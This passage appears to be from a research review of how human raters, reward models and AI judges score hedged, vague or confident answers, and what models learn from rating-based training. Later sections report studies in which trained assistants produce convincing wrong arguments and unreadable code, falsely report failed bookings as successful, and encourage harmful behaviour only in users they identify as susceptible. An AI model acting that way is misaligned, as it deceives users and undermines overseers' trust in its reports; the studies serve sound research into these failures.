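Raters can like a failed conversation even when the agent doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Bodhwani and colleagues weakened some agents, for instance by limiting how many steps they could take. The highest human rating for a conversation with one of these agents, 4.6 out of 7, went to one that broke off in the middle of the task.

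The panel members were onlookers with no refund at stake, so a customer who knew her own account might have judged the same conversations differently. If company policy sometimes required agents to turn customers down, success could also have lowered satisfaction, which would help explain why success and satisfaction were unrelated. Because the researchers did not vary the agents' wording, their results can't show whether a phrase such as "everything is taken care of" raises ratings.

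No known experiment has tested how people rate wording that claims a problem is resolved, though marketing research on customer service may include one. On five-point scales, people judging responses to general questions gave about 1.2 to an unexplained refusal and 1.9 to a rare refusal with a reason, while a language model judging work in a browser gave 3.5 to a failed task that the agent misreported. The difference between the refusal scores and the last score could reflect the raters or the tasks as much as the kind of non-answer.

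A direct test could use the customer's question about her refund, when the shop has not yet paid it. Participants would read the same conversation with one of four endings of similar length: a refusal with a reason, a general explanation of how refunds work, "everything is taken care of", or a plain statement that the shop hasn't sent the money. They would rate their satisfaction, say whether they thought the customer had her money, and then see the account record and rate the reply again. If "everything is taken care of" scored well only among people who believed the money had arrived, its high ratings would come from misleading them. If it also scored well among people who could tell that it left the question open, they would be responding to the reassurance itself.

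## Tests of preference data, reward models and AI judges

If a reward model or an AI judge marks answers down for their wording, it does so every time it scores one. Both are also easier to study than people. A researcher can give a reward model the same answer in two wordings and compare the scores thousands of times, whereas human raters might tire or guess the purpose of the study.

### Hedges, boosters and the reliance game

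Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied hedges and boosters in chat models' answers, how they affect users' decisions, and how they appear in the preference data behind the models. They first put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine 2023 models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of the answers expressed confidence or uncertainty. They then tried 48 other prompts, most of which asked the models to say how certain they were. On average, 20% of those answers contained a booster, such as "I'm confident", and 14% a hedge. Answers with a booster were right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a hedge and 25% for random guessing.

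Boosters are a smaller part of the problem in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), where the models were free to express doubt or not. Only 2.1% of their wrong answers sounded assertive, but 75.3% contained no hedge. Most errors looked like ordinary statements, so it matters how people interpret such statements.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game about the capitals of little-known countries. Players saw a question and the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, but not the answer. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. The 25 players relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after either a booster, such as "I'm certain it's", or a plain opening, such as "The answer is". After a hedge, they relied on Marvin about 10% of the time.

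Three new groups of 25 players then played 50 rounds each, with complete answers and feedback. Relying on Marvin earned a point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong, and looking up the answer scored nothing. In one group, Marvin used boosters only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, and players made the better choice 97% of the time. In another, Marvin gave five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds. Players made the better choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, although the wording was now reliable. In the last group, Marvin hedged five right answers instead, and players made the better choice 66% of the time at first and 98% later.

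So a few confident errors did more lasting harm than a few needless hedges. But the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of players to remove people who weren't trying. That may also have removed some players who were trying but whom Marvin had misled.

### What raters' choices rewarded

Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant to find out why models avoided hedges. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?", each paired with only the opening phrase of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. If those scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that raters would choose the plain opening over the hedged one 99.7% of the time.

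The preferences used to train this reward model were much more evenly balanced. The researchers counted hedges and boosters in four of its training datasets:

| Wording | Share of chosen texts containing it | Share of rejected texts containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Boosters | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Raters chose plain texts 9% more often than hedged texts, and also 9% more often than texts with boosters. Whether 9% means percentage points or a relative difference, raters picked the plain text no more than about 55 times in 100. The reward model seems to have turned a slight tendency into a near certainty, but the comparison is rough because raters don't normally compare anything like an opening phrase with no answer after it, and a reward model's scores can be erratic on unfamiliar text.

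Zhou's team concluded that human raters have a bias against uncertainty but not a bias towards certainty. If raters liked boosters, models trained on their choices would use words like "definitely" too often, and a developer could count those words and penalise them. A dislike of hedges instead produces plain statements, which contain no such words to penalise. Users might go on relying on these statements as heavily as the players relied on Marvin, even if every booster were removed. In the refund example, the false reply with the highest score might well be "Yes, we have paid your refund", without the "definitely". To correct a dislike of hedges, a developer has to know which answers are doubtful and reward expressions of doubt in those answers.

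But the counts don't prove that raters disliked hedging itself, because the hedged answers may have been worse. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. A rater who cared only about correctness and caught a few errors would therefore choose hedged answers less often. The name of one of the four datasets, "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", also suggests that not every label came from a person.

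### Rewriting an answer twice

Counterfactual testing separates the effect of wording from the effects of the qualities that usually accompany it. For example, a researcher could ask a language model to add doubt to the shop's plain reply, "No, we have not paid your refund yet," and change nothing else. The researcher would then compare a reward model's scores for the two versions. But the language model might also tidy the grammar, drop a detail or add other phrases, and those changes would affect the score too.

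The researcher therefore asks the language model for a second rewrite that removes the doubt, then compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both contain the model's writing habits, so much of the error from rewriting cancels out. Reber and colleagues introduced this procedure, called RATE. It can't cancel all of the error. For example, if adding doubt lengthens the reply and removing it shortens the reply again, the two rewrites still differ in length as well as doubt.

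Bharadwaj and colleagues used this procedure to test five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote and rewrote answers to 100 questions. Three people compared each pair of versions, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers then collected the choices of three AI judges and four reward models. The reward models were all trained on the same public preference dataset.

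They calculated two rates for each feature:

skew = pairs where the model chooses the version with more of the feature ÷ all pairs

miscalibration = pairs where the model and most people choose differently ÷ all pairs

Suppose people choose the version with more jargon in two of ten pairs, and a reward model chooses it in five. The skews are 20% and 50%. The miscalibration, or the share of pairs on which their choices differ, is between 30% and 70%. It reaches 70% if they never choose the same jargon-heavy answer. Tossing a coin for each pair would give a miscalibration of about 50%.

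### Vagueness, lists and other features

The reward models chose the longer and the more technical version far more often than people did:

| Feature | How often reward models chose the version with more of it | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About half the time |

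Reward models and people chose flattering answers at similar rates, but they disagreed on about 41% of the pairs, which is not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs. The AI judges chose the flattering version more often than either, roughly 75 to 85% of the time.

Vagueness matters most here because a vague reply can fail to answer the question. In one example, the question was how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. People preferred an answer that described particular methods, but the reward models gave a higher score to a broad survey that had headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges" and little detail under any of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague claims less in the training data because such claims are harder to prove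 wrong.

In that example the vague answer was also a list of labelled points, while the specific one was continuous prose. Part of the reward models' apparent preference for vagueness may therefore be a preference for lists. The human judgments of vagueness came from the researchers themselves, who judged all 100 pairs because most of the questions concerned their own field. For each of the other four features, they recruited 300 online participants. The researchers knew the purpose of the study and could tell what the vague version left out. People unfamiliar with the subject might have been as lenient as the evaluators who were satisfied with DeepSeek's vague reply about bus refunds.

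*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a broader study of layout, found less of a gap between people and models. Human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favoured lists, bold text, links and emojis. Making less than 1% of the training data favour a format was enough to give a reward model a significant bias towards it.

Raters' choices are also a poor guide to what they think of a feature by itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from their reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, people chose the jargon-heavy version only 20.9% of the time. Different people made the two sets of choices, but a likely explanation is that jargon often accompanies real expertise in ordinary answers, and people preferred simpler words once rewriting had separated the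 two. The reward models' rate of 47.5% was much closer to the rate in the training data, which suggests that they had learned the raters' choices fairly well but not the reasons for them.

### Teaching a reward model with added pairs

The same rewriting can produce training data to correct a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that raters had rejected. They then trained the reward model to score the preferred answer above the altered one. Training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

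Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, for which miscalibration fell by about 23 and 17 percentage points. Miscalibration fell by 3 points for length, well within the margin of error, and rose by 4 to 5 points for structure and flattery, also within the margin.

The method can overcorrect because every new pair puts the added feature in the losing answer, which can teach the reward model that the feature is always bad. That may be nearly true of vagueness, but it isn't true of lists, which people favored about as much as the reward models did before the correction. Each new pair also includes an answer that raters had already rejected for other reasons, so the pairs don't teach the reward model to ignore style when two answers are equally good.

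### When the right answer sounds unsure

Hedges were not among those five features, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested them directly in *One Bias After Another*. They used five reward models. Four were recent and near the top of public rankings, and the fifth was the OpenAssistant model from Zhou's study. The questions came from four sets with known answers, including school mathematics and a broad test of academic subjects. Each model scored replies in the form "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X."

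The researchers first set out how a fair reward model should rank the four possible replies:

correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

In this ranking, a needless hedge can lower a correct answer, but it should never put that answer below a wrong one.

The reward models' accuracy, meaning how often they scored the correct answer above a wrong one, fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer contained a hedge. On the mathematics questions, the reward model that led the main public ranking scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one 26.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

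| Reward model | Points of accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged | Points lost after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, from 2023 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen, small | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen, large | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Hedges reduced the oldest model's accuracy the least, but its accuracy was also the lowest without them. On a separate set of mathematics answers, it did no better than chance even without hedges. The results therefore show that better reward models still penalize hedges, but not that newer ones penalize them more. The test also used only one hedge, a fairly strong one in the first person, so a milder phrase such as "probably" might reduce accuracy less.

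### Removing a direction from a reward model

Fein's team repaired the reward models without retraining them. Before a reward model gives a score, it turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. The researchers collected these positions for hedged and plain versions of the same answers and averaged each group. A line from the plain average to the hedged one gives a direction, p, that stands for hedging. For each new answer, they removed whatever part of its position h lay along that direction:

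new position = h − (p · h)p

In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and hedging runs along the first axis, the new position is (0, 4). The reward model then computes its score from the new position, so two answers whose positions differ only along p get the same score.

The table shows that hedging the correct answer made little difference to accuracy after the repair. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer general test, stayed at 70.1%. The repair also worked on answers unlike those used to find the direction. In 257 cases on RewardBench 2 where the repair changed the reward model's choice, GPT-5.1 rated the newly chosen answer as expressing more uncertainty than the previous choice, on average 3.29 out of 10 compared with 2.40.

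The repair has a drawback, because doubt is sometimes informative. Before it, when recent reward models could identify the correct answer, they scored the plain version above the hedged one 85 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Afterwards, they did so only 56 to 77% of the time. Fein and colleagues also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured the correlation between each reward model's preference for higher confidence and its ability to answer the question. Completely removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the large Skywork-Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama, where the method removed useful information along with the bias. Removing the directions at half strength left Skywork-Llama's correlation unchanged.

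Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. When the researchers added a user's wrong answer to questions that a reward model could otherwise answer correctly, the reward models favored that answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. On mathematics questions that AllenAI-Llama got wrong without help, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 96% of the time before the change and 28% afterwards. The change also made it favor wrong suggestions more often. A preference for the writing style of particular language models was also too complex for this kind of repair.

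Most of the tests used questions with checkable answers. It is harder to tell whether a repair has helped with the open-ended questions that people often ask, because nobody can list which hedged answers are correct and which unhedged ones are wrong.

### AI judges and expressions of doubt

AI judges can penalise hedges even when they are given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five AI judges, which decided whether answers were correct by comparing them with a reference answer. Llama-3-8B, a small judge, accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, 90% when they had a booster and 48% when they had a hedge. A larger version accepted 95%, 94% and 92%. Human judges in the same study based their decisions on correctness and were not swayed by hedges, which suggests that people penalise doubt less when they can check the answer.

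*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem persists with stronger judges. The study used 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each paper, with instructions to keep the claims, evidence and length the same. Six AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the versions separately and rated them from 1 to 10. The same model wrote both versions, so its habits affected both.

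The reviewers consistently favoured the confident versions, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of hedges from that of boosters. The rewriting changed the number of hedges much more than the number of boosters. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions, while boosters ranged only from 0.7 to 3.2. Hedges may therefore explain most of the preference, but testing that would require versions that differ only in hedges or only in boosters.

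Newer judges don't seem to be less biased in general. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues topped automatic benchmarks with a fixed reply unrelated to the questions. Developers have since replaced the judges of that time, but in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance across twelve tests of bias, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o. Those tests did not include fixed replies. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covered twelve biases, including assertiveness, and found that strong judges and reward models remained highly susceptible to several of them.

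### Where hedges win

Answers with more hedges can also get higher ratings. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a dataset of questions about images, with answers rated by the AI judge GPT-4V. Among answers of similar length, the preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones (2,664 versus 1,794). The share of answers with at least one hedge differed much less (60.6% versus 55.5%), so the difference came mostly from the number of hedges in each answer that hedged.

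This comparison has the same weakness as the counts in Zhou's study, since better answers may contain more hedges for other reasons. Liang's team therefore ran an experiment on 96 answers about images. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", added the opening "Based on the visual information in the image", and ended with a sentence of filler. Average scores from three 2026 AI judges rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points, for example from 2.38 to 2.58 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judges also marked one to three fewer answers as containing invented details. But the three changes were made together, so the opening or the filler could have raised the scores instead of the hedges.

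Whether a hedge helps or hurts may depend on whether it describes the speaker, as in "I'm not entirely sure", or the picture, as in "appears to be". Gaertig and Simmons found a similar difference with human advisers, who were rated lower when they said they were "not sure" but not when they said that one outcome was "more likely". In the image dataset, "appears to be" and its variants were 1.85 times as common in preferred answers, while "might be" was only 1.15 times as common. The results for the conference papers complicate this explanation, because the hedges in the cautious versions were also impersonal ("appears challenging"), yet the AI reviewers favoured the confident versions.

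Correctness could also affect the scores. The judges marked more than half of the original image answers as containing something invented. If there is no dog, saying there "appears to be" one is a smaller mistake than saying there is one, so a judge might be right to score the hedged version higher. That would match the ranking that Fein and colleagues set out, though most of their reward models scored wrong answers stated plainly above hedged ones. Liang's team could test this by adding only the hedges and comparing the effect on right and wrong answers.

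A third possibility is that hedges barely lower ratings where readers expect them. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted expressions of confidence in several kinds of text and found that their use varied widely. It also varies with the audience. People hedge more with a boss or a teacher, partly out of politeness, and commercial models almost always expressed uncertainty when they answered trivia questions as a citizen addressing a monarch. Picture descriptions often include inferences such as "suggesting that they are friends", so a richer description may contain more hedges. The cautious versions of the conference papers, by contrast, had far more hedges than the originals. This evidence is about how people and models write, so it doesn't show whether judges are more lenient toward hedges they expect.

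Training can also reverse a reward model's or judge's preference, as it has with length. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct mathematics answers from about 170 words to about 480 without changing the result. The OpenAssistant model scored the short correct answers above wrong ones 49.5% of the time and the long correct answers 83.7% of the time. The newer AllenAI-Llama, whose developers had chosen training data to avoid a preference for long answers, did so 81.2% of the time for the short answers and 56.2% for the long ones. Deducting points for length, on the assumption that all reward models favour it, would make AllenAI-Llama score even more correct answers below wrong ones.

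## Training experiments: what models learn from ratings

A reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores does not necessarily make the assistant trained with it worse. To test whether it does, researchers compare a model before and after training on ratings.

Experiments need to measure separately whether the model's wording becomes more confident, whether its calibration gets worse, and whether raters accept more of its wrong answers, because any of these can happen alone. If a model's stated confidence and its accuracy both rise from 70% to 90%, it sounds surer but is as well calibrated as before. If its stated confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy falls, its calibration gets worse although its wording hasn't changed. A shop's AI assistant could convince more customers of a false claim that their refund is on its way by inventing a transaction number, without sounding more certain.

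### Wrong answers that convinced more raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of about 34 tests.

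The researchers trained small open models, with about 7 billion parameters, in two reading runs and one programming run. One reading run used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used a reward model trained on votes from Arena. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so in the programming run they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated human raters, who in a pilot ran an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

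People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the model wrote each answer before or after training. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

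| | Reading, reward from people's verdicts | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the runs. In the first run, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

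Raters didn't make more mistakes through lack of effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the run, made more mistakes after training, so the rise wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The model's programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs now often passed. In one case, a program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full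 test set. The program from before training had passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to see. These changes could mislead raters even without confident wording.

### Why only shared errors count

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, a model that had stopped making obvious mistakes could seem more misleading than before. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and raters accept 10% of the obvious errors and 60% of the subtle ones. The false approval rate is 35%. If training fixes all the obvious errors and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 60%, although no wrong answer has become more convincing.

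Using only shared errors keeps the questions the same. The reading task had only two options, so the model must have picked the same wrong answer both times, and only the argument differed.

However, the false approval rate does not show how many wrong answers raters accept in total. If training halved the number of errors, raters might accept fewer of them even at a higher rate. Correctness hardly changed here, so the total probably rose. The comparison was also fairly small, with about 100 shared errors in each run.

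The team also rewarded models for true correctness instead and had people judge answers to a subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false approval rate rose much less. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused most of the effect.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examine the code and dispute the claim by Wen's team that its method was a standard form of RLHF. They found that in the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. In a check they ran with GPT-4o, it classified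 86 to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question.

The model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so training could improve little besides the argument. When Chandna's team reran the original code, the trained models settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

The team then repeated the Arena-vote run, this time giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and instructed it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a fall from about 52% to about 50% in the original run. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the new model or the new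 instructions also had an effect.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three runs, and they did not repeat the human ratings. Without those ratings, the false approval rate after these repairs is unknown, since a model can become more accurate and also more persuasive when it is wrong. Their criticism applies less to the programming result, because its reward came from real tests. However, the programming experiment cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

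Wen's team said they limited the information deliberately, to represent raters who can't check everything. That reasonably describes many raters, including the customer who can't see the shop's records. It fits the model less well, because an assistant that answers questions about a document has normally received the document. The reading runs are therefore better evidence about training where neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth than about RLHF in general.

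The three-minute time limit also matters, because most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, so raters could only search it for evidence. More time would probably reduce the false approval rate, though perhaps not the difference between the two models. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ for more or less capable raters.

### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

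Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two pairs of models, each with one version from before preference training and one from after. They asked the models multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The earlier versions gave a range of scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores.

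To find out why, the team added random confidence scores to answers in RewardBench and had reward models rate the results. When the same answer appeared once with a high score (7 to 10) and once with a low one (0 to 3), the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even if the answer was the worse of its original pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

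Leng's team developed two ways to correct this. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model before the assistant trains on it. (PPO is a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF.) The researchers take the chosen and the rejected answer from each preference pair and make two copies of each, one with high confidence and one with low. They then train the existing reward model further to reduce this penalty:

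−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer with that level of confidence. The penalty shrinks as the reward model learns to favour high confidence in chosen answers and low confidence in rejected ones.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores while the assistant trains. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, gets a score r for the rest, and compares that with m, a running average of recent scores. The reward is then

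r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average m is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the assistant states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with 90% confidence and 0.8 with 10%. Confidence therefore pays only when the answer is better than average.

The table gives the calibration error and accuracy of one model, Llama3-8B, when it answered without reasoning first:

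| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.09, 87% | 0.07, 91% | 0.03, 90% | 0.03, 91% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 0.21, 72% | 0.17, 76% | 0.12, 77% | 0.05, 77% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.46, 41% | 0.43, 47% | 0.40, 47% | 0.35, 45% |

PPO-M and PPO-C both reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy, and the models did about as well as ordinary RLHF models on general tests of conversation. But the stated confidence scores did not become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the everyday questions, discrimination was 0.58 after ordinary RLHF, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C, where 0.5 is guessing. A model that is right 77% of the time and gives a confidence score of 77% for every answer has almost no calibration error, but a user can't tell from the scores which answers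 to doubt.

Neither method needs an answer key, which makes both easier to use, but they treat an answer as good if the reward model or its training data favours it. If raters missed an error, the assistant may learn to state it confidently.

### More confident and better calibrated

Leng and colleagues found mixed effects of ordinary RLHF on calibration, although they write that it made calibration worse. They tested Llama3-8B on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and ordinary RLHF lowered the calibration error in nine of the twelve comparisons. For their other model, Mistral-7B, it mostly changed the error by less than two percentage points.

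The mathematics problems show that a model can become more confident and better calibrated at the same time. With step-by-step reasoning, RLHF raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 74% and reduced its calibration error from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, this error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so average confidence rose only from 98.5% to 99.6%, much less than accuracy did. Its discrimination stayed close to guessing, at 0.51 before RLHF and 0.52 after.

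*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, but it didn't fix the underlying calibration problem. Training the model to imitate suitable examples restored good calibration. These experiments used benchmark tasks instead of user ratings, so they are more useful for interpreting calibration scores than for understanding what models learn from raters.

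*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still reports that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. Part of the disagreement may be because many of the older studies examined the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, while Leng's team examined the confidence score it states.

Models may also be overconfident for reasons other than raters liking it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. The chat format alone could therefore account for some of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes another possibility, "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability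 on the preferred answer and neglects alternatives that may also be right. A rise in overconfidence after RLHF therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward favoured confident wording.

None of this recent work appears to have had people judge a model's wrong answers before and after training. Calibration results can't substitute for such a test, because arguments and unreadable code, rather than stated probabilities, misled Wen's raters.

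### Claims that depart from what the model knows

An assistant trained to please may also claim things it has no evidence for. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In each scenario, a buyer wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support. The assistant's private information about the cheapest product showed that it had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left the matter open. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the buyer that the product had the feature:

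| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, the share of replies that matched the assistant's information fell from 71% to 44%. By the selection arithmetic, correctness should fall only when pleasing answers tend to be less correct, and the researchers built that conflict into two thirds of the scenarios. The experiment therefore can't show how much correctness would fall in ordinary use, where the true answer is often also welcome.

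The model did not seem to have become confused about the facts. The researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the same statements and recorded the probability it assigned to each being true. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |correlation between the model's probability and its claim|

An index of 0 means that a model's claims follow its estimates perfectly, and 1 means that the two are unrelated. A model whose claims always contradicted its estimates would also score 0, since its claims would still depend on them. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF.

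This is the kind of gap DeVilling described between a model's internal estimates and its wording. But it doesn't support DeVilling's claim that truth has no effect on the reward, because after training, the assistant was still much more likely to say that a product had the feature when it did.

Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading wording: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers ("weasel words"), claims without evidence, and paltering (using true statements to mislead). For example, an assistant might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. All four became more common in the shopping scenarios after RLHF. Weasel words increased least, by 26.8%, and paltering most, by 57.8%. The share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating also rose, to more than 80%. Training for satisfaction can therefore produce vagueness as well as confidence, presumably because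 both help the assistant avoid giving bad news.

Paltering also became more harmful. In a statistical model of buyers' decisions, its estimated effect on how well the purchase served the buyer fell from −0.49 to −0.89, while the effect of unsupported claims hardly changed. Ratings given after buyers know what they bought might discourage both behaviors.

The counts of misleading wording are less reliable than the table of false claims. The AI judge that labelled the wording, o3-mini, matched the majority of human labellers 70 to 90% of the time, but those labellers barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The increases were also much smaller on a broader test with 2,400 scenarios, between 7.9% and 9.9%.

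### Failed bookings reported as successes

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. Another language model played the user, who could not see the error and tended to give negative feedback when told about it.

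The assistant learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded. This is the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues predicted, and it shows a model learning from ratings to claim that a problem was resolved when it wasn't. Sometimes the assistant instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never attempted the booking. The experiment had no comparison group of simulated users who could see the error, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding it.

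The researchers then had another AI model remove problematic conversations from the training data. This stopped the false booking reports but didn't remove the incentive for them. The assistant instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In a different setting, users talked to the assistant as they might to a therapist, and only 2% of them gave positive ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, and a developer looking at average ratings could easily miss the problem too.

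Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. Their results show how training on such ratings can affect a model, but they don't measure how often people give those ratings.

### Training on real users' hearts

Meta has tested training on reactions from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicted whether a user of the company's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. Meta trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the heart reward had alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

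| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more per 100,000 replies. But because only the weight differed, the experiment gives clearer evidence of cause than OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update does.

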